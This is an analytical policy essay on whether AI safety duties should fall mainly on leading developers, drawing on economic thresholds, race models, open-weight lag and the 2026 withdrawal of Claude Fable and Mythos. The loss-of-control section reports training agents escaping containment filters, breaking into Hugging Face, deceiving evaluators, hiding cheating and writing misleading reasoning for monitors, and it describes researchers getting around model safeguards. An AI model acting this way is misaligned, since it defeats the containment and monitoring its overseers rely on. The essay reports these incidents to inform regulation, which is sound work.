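Companies in France have responded to such thresholds. Many French labour laws take effect at 50 employees. A firm that reaches that size has had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and follow a special procedure for large layoffs. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016) and found that firms clustered just below 50 employees, with a sharp drop in their number above that size.

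The researchers then used an economic model to estimate the cost of the laws, which had the same effect on firms as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. The economy lost about 3.4 per cent of GDP if wages could not fall easily, but 1.3 per cent if they could fall freely. Because the estimated loss depends so heavily on an assumption about wages, the pile-up is much firmer evidence. Even the pile-up may not be entirely real, since Askenazy, Breda and colleagues later attributed much of it to firms that under-reported their staff. AI developers could likewise move revenue across a threshold on paper without slowing their growth.

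The French pattern should matter less for a developer that is growing very fast. Kahn cites a report that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May 2026 to $65 billion by August, or 38 per cent in about three months. At that rate, a developer would go from $500 million to $575 million in about six weeks, and giving up that growth to save $15 million would be foolish. The incentive is stronger for an established company with steady sales and a small AI business, which might decide not to train a frontier model at all.

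### American banks after 2018

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act imposed stricter supervision on American banks with at least $50 billion in assets, with some duties starting at $10 billion. *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd-Frank Act Size Thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks slowed their growth as they approached these thresholds. In 2018, Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve, the central bank, decide which duties to keep for banks between $100 billion and $250 billion.

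Silicon Valley Bank was one of the banks that benefited. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, had asked the Senate in 2015 to raise the threshold. The bank's assets grew from about $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, and it collapsed in March 2023. The government guaranteed all its deposits, including those above the normal insurance limit, because it feared the panic would spread.

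The Federal Reserve's review, led by Michael Barr, concluded that the lighter rules it adopted after the 2018 law had impeded effective supervision. Silicon Valley Bank would not have faced the Federal Reserve's stress tests until 2024, three years after it crossed $100 billion. The earlier rules would also have set stricter requirements for its holdings of cash and assets it could sell quickly. But supervisors had already found many of the bank's weaknesses and failed to make it fix them, so the higher threshold was only part of the cause. One bank's collapse also can't show how much the change saved the banks that stayed healthy.

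Becker's request shows that companies other than the leaders also lobby over thresholds. A company just above a threshold gains if it is raised, and so do investors in companies that may soon reach it. Sacks invests in start-ups, so he has a stake in the argument, as Amodei does.

| Design | Evidence against it | AI rule that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| Same duties for every company | Vendor concentration after the GDPR | The European presumption, for models above 10^25 operations |
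| Low threshold | American compliance costs that peak at about 500 employees | California's AB 1, at $100 million in research spending |
| Sharp threshold | French firms just below 50 employees; American banks near $10 billion and $50 billion | SB 53's $500 million revenue test |
| High threshold with slow deadlines | Silicon Valley Bank | SB 53's reliance on the previous year's revenue |

The first three findings mostly measure what rules cost companies and markets. None of them measures how much harm the rules prevented, so they can't show that a duty is unjustified. If a precaution prevents more harm than it costs, the findings support helping start-ups pay for it. They are a stronger argument against duties such as detailed paperwork, which may cost a small company a lot while doing little to protect the public.

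### Could the "large" label win customers?

A company in the heavier tier could advertise its status. A hospital that can't judge a model's safety itself may prefer a developer that the government inspects, just as some websites preferred well-known vendors after the GDPR took effect. The duties would then bring the company business as well as costing it money.

A leader can cover the cost with a relatively small increase in sales. If a developer keeps 40 cents of each additional dollar of sales, a $15 million package pays for itself once the label brings in $37.5 million in extra sales. That is about 0.1 per cent of OpenAI's annual revenue, but 7.5 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. An exempt start-up would save the $15 million but might lose the hospital's contract.

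Financial companies have not always wanted such a label. American regulators designated the insurer MetLife as systemically important in 2014, and MetLife sued and won in 2016. GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, sold most of its business and got its designation removed the same year. Evidently neither company thought the prestige was worth the burden. But their designations exposed them to stricter capital rules as well as inspections, so a label with lighter duties might be more attractive.

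Even a label that wins customers may say little about safety. In Burnat and Davidson's model, an AI vendor chooses how much evidence to make available to outsiders and how much to spend on reducing harm. Customers buy only if the evidence reaches a minimum standard, so the vendor meets that standard exactly and goes no further. How much harm it prevents depends on the penalties it expects:

reduction in risk = (penalty ÷ cost of reducing risk) × (exposure from ordinary evidence + exposure from independent audits).

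"Exposure" here is a score for how likely the evidence is to lead to a penalty. In the worked example, the probability of harm is 60 per cent if the vendor does nothing, and the penalty and the cost are equal. When customers find it very hard to switch and there are no independent audits, total exposure is only 0.23, so the vendor cuts the risk by 23 percentage points, to 37 per cent. Making it easier to switch lowers the risk to 27 per cent, and adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. The numbers are illustrations rather than estimates, but they show how a vendor can satisfy its customers and still leave most of the risk in place.

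Customers could come to treat a "large developer" label as a minimum standard. If the law defines "large" by revenue, a hospital would learn from the label that the developer sells a lot and has to file reports. A careful small company could not earn it. A voluntary scheme could avoid this by letting exempt developers request the same inspection and publish the result, perhaps with public help towards the fee. The certificate should name the tests the model passed and leave out the company's size.

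## Whether the danger sits with the market leaders

Heavier duties for the market leaders are easier to justify if the leaders cause more of the danger. Whether they do depends on the kind of harm. Recent incidents give some evidence about loss of control, deliberate misuse and everyday failures.

### Dangers that arise before a model has customers

Loss of control means an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer cannot reliably stop it. Automated AI research may make this more likely. When models write the code and run the experiments for the next model, people check less of the work and have less time to improve their safeguards before a more capable model arrives.

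The most detailed outside evidence on automated research comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. On those figures, Anthropic would have improved them about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

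The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. Outsiders also cannot check it properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative because it could help other developers speed up.

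Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which the company meets if it observes that AI has doubled its pace of progress or expects that it will. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

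None of this depends on how many customers Anthropic has. A developer can pay for computing power with investors' money as well as with sales. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. A revenue test like California's would have left it out of the upper tier even if it had trained the world's most capable model.

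Faster research could eventually concentrate the danger in one company. Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival and doubles its pace while the rival's stays the same. After a year, the leader has made 24 months of progress at the old pace and the rival 12, so the lead has grown from 3 months to 15. A rule that named the leader might then cover most of the risk. But rivals can pay to use the leader's published models in their own research, so they would probably speed up too.

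OpenAI, which has far more users than Anthropic, has also had trouble with models still in development. On 20 September 2026, an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) found a gap in the filters around its training environment and contacted a public chatbot on the internet, after failing to reach search engines directly. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, but they took two and a half hours to end the training run, according to 吴's *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (2026). The kill switch failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

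OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its newest generation of models until 1 October, its second pause in three months. In July, agents in its cybersecurity training and tests broke into some systems at the AI platform Hugging Face. They also opened communications between environments that OpenAI had isolated, deceived the evaluators and tried to hide their cheating, all without human instructions.

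In November OpenAI announced that it now trains frontier models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, 2026). A start-up with an equally capable model would need the same precautions.

The gap between the models developers sell and those they have not released may be widening. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and that the companies had found difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of these models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. The sources disagreed about whether developers can fix this,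 and some thought developers should stop training new models. The sources' names and the test results are not public, so it is hard to judge how typical the failures were.

Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." But a rule based on reach would not cover an internal model, because such a model has no customers to count. The regulator would lose track of the model just when its developer had decided it was too dangerous to sell. SB 53 avoids this problem by requiring reports on internal use, but only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

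Developers other than the market leaders have had such incidents too. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) recounts that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. Meta's model, which was still in development, got onto the internet because an independent testing company had set up the test wrongly, according to the article *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). The quality of a developer's contractors therefore matters too.

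Published incidents also give a biased picture of which developers are dangerous. OpenAI could report what happened on 20 September because its monitoring caught it. A developer with poor monitoring might have had a similar escape and not known about it.

### Attackers who don't need the best model

Since September 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in cyberattacks that use AI. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model search for weaknesses in a network and exploit them with little human help. Security professionals built them to test their clients' defences. Attackers most often use one called Artex, which was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October.

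A framework needs a model to run it. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as writing that attackers combine the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot stop an attacker by closing an account. An API is the connection through which other software sends requests to a model. Illegal resellers sell that connection to people the developer might refuse, so it is hard for the developer to know who is using its model.

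Duties on the leaders can therefore deal with only part of the problem. Stricter checks on who holds an account would make resold access scarcer and more expensive, but they would also make open models more attractive. The NCSC gave no figures for how many attackers use each.

Most attackers also don't seem to need the newest abilities. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks search faster and more thoroughly than people do, at little cost. They are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though later ones may be quieter. For attacks of this kind, a model six months behind the best may be good enough.

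A few months might matter more for attacks that only the best models can carry out. On 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute reported that two models had solved its hardest hacking test, a simulated network in which it had planted no flaws. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the NCSC calling the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". How long only the leaders have such an ability depends on how quickly open-weight developers catch up.

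Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag with an Artificial Analysis index that puts old and new models on one scale. For each major open-weight model, he counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. Five of his results appear below.

The last column applies them to the invented example from earlier, in which a $15 million package of precautions on one model averts $40 million of expected harm a year. It assumes that an exempt open-weight developer takes no precautions and that every attacker switches to its model as soon as it catches up. The precautions on the leader's model then avert

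$40 million × (days of lag ÷ 365).

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release | Harm averted by precautions on the leader alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 | $7 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 | $8 million |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 | $10 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 | $14 million |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 | $19 million |

If the leader must maintain the precautions for a full year, they are worthwhile only when the lag exceeds 137 days. Of these models, only Amazon's was that far behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed Ergo's score before Ergo came out. On these assumptions, a rule that binds only the leaders doesn't look worthwhile, even though the same precautions would be well worth taking if every capable model had them.

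The assumptions are harsh, because some attackers will stay with the model they know, and the leader will usually have released a better model by then, which will need the precautions again. The table also leaves out a benefit of the delay. Hospitals and software companies can use those weeks to repair the weaknesses that the leader's model has found. A rule on the leaders alone gives defenders time to prepare for each new ability, so its value depends on whether they use that time.

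Other measurements give a similar delay. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's figure of about four months for the average lag, and calculates 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. In that data, the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means the best closed model can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model can (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5)). If the closed model completes 12-hour tasks half the time, the open one completes tasks of about 7 hours at the same rate.

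The lag also grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. If no better open model came out within six months of its release, the lag over that period would average about 154 days, which is the initial 64 plus half of the roughly 180 days added.

These averages may not hold for any particular danger. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring all models with a single set of benchmarks, because every benchmark suits the era that produced it. A model could match last summer's leader at coding and still be far behind it at breaking into networks, or the reverse. Raschka counted only closed models that the public could use, so the lag behind developers' private models must be longer, which makes the private models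 more valuable to steal.

If the general lag did hold for hacking, an open model could solve the AI Security Institute's hardest test between early February and late May 2027. A regulator would have to act before the model's release, because nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded, and users can often remove the safeguards. The developer would have to test the model, then remove the dangerous ability or withhold the weights.

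The two developers at the front of the open-weight field also show that market position is a poor guide to this danger. Moonshot is a fairly young Chinese company, and Amazon is one of the richest companies in the world but not a leader in AI models. A rule for the three leading developers would miss both. A revenue test that counts all sales would easily catch Amazon if it had used enough training compute. A capability trigger could catch both companies wherever the law applies to them.

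### Mistakes multiplied by users

Ordinary failures do depend on reach, because

total harm = number of users × failures per user × damage per failure.

Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT had about 4.5 times as many monthly users as Claude in May 2026. If each failure did the same damage, Claude would have to fail about 4.5 times as often per user to do as much total harm.

At this scale, even rare problems affect many people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also reported that a new version of its model responded as the company wanted in 91 per cent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent.

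If real conversations had improved by the same 14 percentage points, 168,000 more people a week would have received a suitable response. The same improvement at a company with 8 million users would have helped 1,680. (OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were difficult, so the true numbers are probably lower.)

A developer with many users can also spread a small misjudgement widely. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily, and began to withdraw it three days later. Some expert testers had thought the new version felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because trials with a small share of users had gone well. A duty to act on the expert testers' doubts might have helped, but a duty to try each update on 1 per cent of customers might not have, since people tend to like flattery.

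An outage at a popular developer also affects more people. One in June 2025 disrupted ChatGPT for more than ten hours. The harm depends on whether users can switch to another model, and it grows faster than the number of users when services that back each other up fail together. A government can cause a similar interruption, as the United States did when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

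The number of users is a better guide to everyday harm than market share. A developer with 80 per cent of a market of one million people reaches 800,000 of them, while one with 5 per cent of a market of a billion reaches 50 million. Market share matters mostly when customers would have no other developer to switch to.

Even a count of a developer's users can leave out many people who use its models through other companies. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that mainly runs open-weight models for other businesses, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens of text a day by August 2026. That was twice the volume OpenAI's API handled at the end of March, although the OpenAI figure is older and leaves out ChatGPT. Many people who use those open-weight models have probably never heard of the companies that trained them. If one of the models gives dangerous medical advice,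 the developer may not know how many people saw it and cannot correct the copies that others are running.

### Are smaller or trailing developers less careful?

The leaders' rivals may pose more danger, because a developer that is behind may skip tests to catch up, and one with few customers has less business to lose in a scandal. But the leaders are also racing each other, and some of the employees who spoke to Axios feared that their executives would put profits above safety.

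The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, had outside experts grade eight developers' safety practices for the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. The grades cover six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Scores use the American grade-point scale, where 4 is an A and 1 is a D.

| Developer | Safety Index grade, December 2025 | Score |
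|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | D | 1.17 |

The three leading developers had the best grades, well ahead of xAI. The other four in the index, Zhipu, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, all scored between 0.98 and 1.12. On this evidence, trailing developers are less careful. A law that put its strictest duties only on the leaders would spare the companies with the worst safety practices.

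Revenue does not explain the difference in scores. Meta had revenue of more than $160 billion in 2024 and scored 1.10, while Zhipu scored 1.12 with less than a thousandth of that revenue. Meta could have paid for any precaution that Anthropic took, which weakens the argument that small companies fall short because they cannot afford to be careful.

A grade for a whole company can also hide differences between its models. Developers sell faster, cheaper models alongside their best ones, and customers tend to use the cheaper ones for large volumes of routine work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's best model cheats on 5 per cent of its tasks, for example by faking a test result, and its cheap model cheats on 40 per cent. If customers sent half a million tasks to each, the cheap model would account for 200,000 of the 225,000 cases of cheating. A regulator that tested only the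 best model would miss most of them.

The index relies heavily on what companies disclose, so a careful but secretive developer would get a poor grade. The grades are also a year old, and the index covers too few companies to separate the effect of trailing the market leaders from that of other traits, such as being Chinese or having a particular chief executive.

A good grade doesn't show that a company can contain its models, either. OpenAI had the second-best grade in December 2025, and its agents broke into Hugging Face about seven months later. Those agents ran on unreleased models that the graders could not examine. A regulator would need to examine a developer's unreleased models as well as its stated practices, and would learn more from them than from its market share.

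| Harm | Best predictor of risk | What can raise or lower the risk | How much market share adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, including through automated research | Capability, counting unreleased models | Containment, monitoring and security | Almost nothing, because the danger comes before any sale |
| Attacks that only the best models can carry out | Capability | Account checks, and protection of the weights from theft | A little, for roughly two to six months after each advance |
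| Familiar cyberattacks | Safeguards | Whether anyone can download the model; how well the victims protect themselves | Almost nothing, because trailing models are good enough |
| Everyday errors and bad advice | Reach | How often the model fails, and how quickly the developer corrects it | Some, but the number of users is a better measure |
| Outages and withdrawn models | Reach | Whether customers have a tested replacement | A good deal, if customers cannot switch |

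## What rivals do when only the leader is restrained

A duty that makes the leading developer safer can still leave the public worse off if a less careful competitor overtakes it. Researchers have built several models of this problem, and the United States came close to testing it in June 2026.

### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins, where

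score = c − s.

The winner then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner succeeds, each other team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it values a rival's success no more than a disaster.

Each team chooses the safety level that suits it best, given what the others do. If any capability between 0 and 1 is equally likely and enmity is 1, the chance of a disaster is 50 per cent when two teams know nothing about either's capability, and 67 per cent when they know both. With five teams, the figures are 80 and 83 per cent. For two fully informed teams, halving enmity cuts the risk from 67 to 42 per cent.

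Information adds to the danger because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. How far it cuts them depends on its lead, L. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win by choosing just under s − L, which is then roughly its payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s. So it overtakes when

s − L > (1 − e) × s, which means s > L ÷ e.

The leader therefore takes precautions up to L ÷ e and stops there. A bigger lead makes it more careful.

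### Two firms and one duty

Suppose a leader is three months ahead of its only rival. The leader's project has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and the rival's has a 20 per cent chance. A new duty on the leader alone would cut the leader's risk to 5 per cent but delay its project. For now, assume the rival doesn't react and only the first firm to finish can cause a disaster.

| Duty on the leader | Who finishes first | Chance of disaster |
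|---|---|---|
| None | Leader, by 3 months | 10% |
| Causes a 2-month delay | Leader, by 1 month | 5% |
| Causes a 4-month delay | Rival, by 1 month | 20% |

The duty reduces the danger if it sets the leader back by less than its lead. If it sets the leader back by more, the danger doubles, even though the leader itself has become safer. A regulator will seldom know exactly how large the lead is. If p is the probability that the duty makes the leader lose first place, the chance of a disaster is 5% × (1 − p) + 20% × p, which is below the original 10% only when p is less than a third.

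The leader's position is more delicate if its rival reacts. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 without regulation, so the chance of a disaster is 40 per cent. The table shows what happens if the law sets a minimum safety level for the leader alone or for both firms.

| Legal minimum | Leader alone bound | Both firms bound |
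|---|---|---|
| None | Leader wins, 40% chance of disaster | Leader wins, 40% |
| 0.5 | Leader wins, 40% | Leader wins, 20% |
| 0.7 | Rival wins, 60% | Leader wins, about 0% |
| 0.9 | Rival wins, 40% | Leader wins, 0% |
| 1.0 | Rival wins, 30% | Leader wins, 0% |

Requiring a minimum precaution level of 0.7 from the leader alone is worse than having no rule, because the rival must undercut the leader by 0.3 to win and so drops to 0.4. A stricter minimum lets the rival win while taking more precautions. Above 0.9, the public is safer than with no rule, even though the leader loses.

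Binding both firms works much better than binding only the leader. With a common minimum safety level of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.8, more than the law requires, and can still win because the rival cannot legally go below 0.5.

The model exaggerates the pressure to cut corners because it assumes a single race in which the loser earns nothing. Real developers release new AI systems every few months and can do good business in second or third place. The model also leaves out the danger that a losing developer's system can cause a disaster too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment with an idealised AI race, gives some support to the idea that trailing developers take more risks (cited in *Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026).

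### When the leader's precautions let a newcomer in

In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) found a way in which heavier safety duties on an incumbent could help newcomers compete, though critics of tiered duties expect them to protect incumbents. They asked how much training data a newcomer needs to match the performance of an incumbent that must meet a stricter safety standard. Each company uses some of its data to train its model for performance and the rest to train it for safety. These aims partly conflict, so the safety data makes the model somewhat less useful.

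Even an incumbent with unlimited data can't keep the newcomer out, because the safety standard limits how well its model can perform. If the incumbent has a finite number of examples, N, the newcomer needs a number proportional to

N^c.

The exponent c is 1 when N is small. As N grows, c falls to about 0.75 (based on a figure from research on language models) and finally to 0. At 0.75, when the incumbent collects 16 times as much data, the newcomer needs only 8 times as much to keep up. At 0, the newcomer needs no more data to keep up, even if the incumbent collects more.

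The newcomer's advantage shrinks quickly as the two safety standards converge. If the incumbent has unlimited data, halving the gap between the best performance each company could reach multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about 8, or by about 15 when the gap is already small.

Heavier duties on the leader could therefore make the market more competitive, but the newcomer enters by being less safe. Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that this leads to "a race to the bottom for safety". They assume that every customer picks the model that performs best, and they don't ask whether the newcomer would survive for long. The result applies only to precautions that make a model less useful, so it doesn't cover guarding the model's parameters against theft or reporting incidents, which cost money but don't make its answers worse.

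### Suppliers that leave safety to their customers

A duty can also change what a company's suppliers do. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that supplies a general-purpose model and a customer that adapts it for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. The developer invests in safety first, the customer adds to it, and the two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product.

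In a simple version with invented numbers, each company receives an amount equal to the product's final safety and pays the square of its own contribution. Without regulation, each contributes 0.5, so the product's safety is 1.0 and each company makes 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75.

Suppose the law requires the customer to deliver safety of at least 0.9. The developer can choose to contribute nothing, because the customer has to make up the difference. That raises the developer's profit to 0.9, cuts the customer's to 0.09 and reduces the product's safety to 0.9, from 1.0 without the rule. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer explains that a "weak" rule is one set at or below the level the companies would have reached anyway.

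Rules for both companies can work better. If the law requires 0.6 units of safety from the developer and 1.2 in the finished product, each company contributes 0.6 and earns 1.2 − 0.36 = 0.84. The product is safer and both companies earn more, because each can rely on the other to do its share.

The result suggests a problem with exempting small developers. If hospitals have to meet a modest safety standard and their small supplier has no duties, the supplier may leave the safety work to them, which a large supplier with its own duties could not do. The result doesn't predict that Google would relax if the law restrained only OpenAI, because the companies it covers are supplier and customer, not rivals.

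### Rivals that copy the leader

Rivals may imitate a safe leader instead of undercutting it. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates populations of 100 to 1,024 developers that race against their neighbours in a network. Each developer either pays for precautions or skips them and moves faster. The first to finish wins a large prize, but a developer that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Developers occasionally compare their results with a neighbour's and tend to copy the neighbour if it did better.

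In a short race where skipping precautions makes developers 1.5 times as fast, everyone would be better off if all developers took precautions when the risk of disaster is between 33 and 78 per cent. Unsafe developers usually take over anyway when all developers have about the same number of neighbours. This happens less often when a few hubs have far more neighbours than the rest, and making those hubs permanently safe reduces unsafe development further.

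In a long race, making one hub (a highly connected developer) act safely was usually enough to get the whole population to do the same. This was harmful when the risk was low, because everyone slowed down and lost useful innovation.

This is the best theoretical case for restraining only the most influential developers, but it depends on the safe hub remaining successful enough for others to copy. A hub does well because it competes in many races and adds up its winnings. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's winnings by its number of neighbours, the advantage of having hubs almost disappeared. A duty that eliminated the leader's profits would therefore give rivals little reason to copy the leader. Frontier AI also has perhaps a dozen developers, so a result from a network of a thousand may not hold there.

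### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

The nearest real case began on 12 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an export-control order that barred foreign nationals anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it withdrew both models from everyone, three days after launching them.

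Fable and Mythos shared an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defending computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws.

Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones the order didn't cover, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is right, the government restrained one supplier of an ability that attackers could get elsewhere.

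The restraint applied to Anthropic alone for only about two weeks. According to RANE (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) treated this news as the answer to whether the government had singled out Anthropic.

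The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI got the go-ahead on 7 July, after further testing, for a broad launch, which it set for 9 July. A White House official denied that companies needed such permission.

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reported that the testing firm Vals AI ranked it second overall, behind Fable 5 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the order had still been in force, the highest-ranked publicly available model would have been Chinese.

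Even so, the order probably didn't cause Moonshot's launch, which came only 35 days later. That is very little time to design and train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. ChinaTechNews' *What Does the Latest Development from China's Moonshot AI Mean for Competitors?* (2026) notes that trade trackers had already expected a somewhat smaller model in the third quarter.

The episode is also weak evidence on whether rivals cut their precautions when the leader slows down. The order stopped Anthropic from selling two models but let it continue its research, so the company lost sales without necessarily losing any of its technical lead. The order lasted 19 days, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI, Google or Moonshot skipped tests to take advantage of it. A longer restriction might have had a very different effect.

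The case is better evidence of how restraint harms the restrained company. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Jagadeesan and colleagues assume this conflict between safety and performance, and some frustrated programmers may well have tried a competitor. Anthropic later called for strong regulation "applied equally across frontier model developers". A restrained leader has a commercial reason to want that, but under the race model the public also has a reason to want it.

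The federal framework that followed covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", as quoted by the Center for American Progress. If "today's" refers to a fixed date, the framework will cover more developers as their models reach that level. If it refers to the most advanced models at any given time, developers just behind the leaders will stay outside the framework however capable their models become.

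### Would a slowdown help Chinese developers?

David Sacks warned in June that limiting access to the best American models risked losing the race with China (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). China could gain customers while American models are unavailable, or overtake American developers in capability.

The more immediate risk is losing customers. Two days after the order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited Fable and Mythos to illustrate the danger of relying too heavily on particular models. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment said that open Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some purposes. He added that no other country was close to the United States in building data centres or producing chips.

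Chinese models were already gaining ground for other reasons. On OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, American models' share of traffic fell from about 70 to 30 per cent in the year to August 2026. The order was in force for 19 days of that year. Fortune (2026) attributes the shift to the Chinese models' combination of price and performance. OpenRouter's figures exclude most people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly.

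A shortage of computing power can stop a rival from taking the leader's customers. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had outgrown its capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). A shortage matters less for an open-weight model, because other companies can host it.

How a safety duty affects the leader's advantage in capability depends on whether it delays releases or slows research. Suppose American developers are 120 days ahead. If every new model has to wait 30 days for approval, their lead in public models falls to 90 days and stays there, because developers can work on the next model during the wait. If a duty instead slows their research by 10 per cent, the lead shrinks by 3 days a month and disappears after 40 months. If it slows their research by half, the lead disappears after 8 months.

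The 19-day withdrawal was less than a third as long as the shortest recent open-weight lag, 64 days. The calculation also assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their pace, but they would probably slow down somewhat if they had fewer advances by the leaders to learn from. Protecting models and research secrets against theft could also lengthen the American lead.

This objection also applies to equal duties, and it may be weaker against duties that bind only one leader. Three American companies are close together at the front, so slowing one leaves two to compete with China, while an equal duty slows all three. But one of the two unrestrained companies may be less careful than the one the law restrained.

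### Limits that bind whoever is ahead

Some proposals, such as Amodei's September call for a joint slowdown, would restrain the leader without naming it. In the race model, such an agreement lets the leader take more precautions than it could risk alone. Armstrong and colleagues likewise suggest that teams that trust one another could agree to stop undercutting each other on safety.

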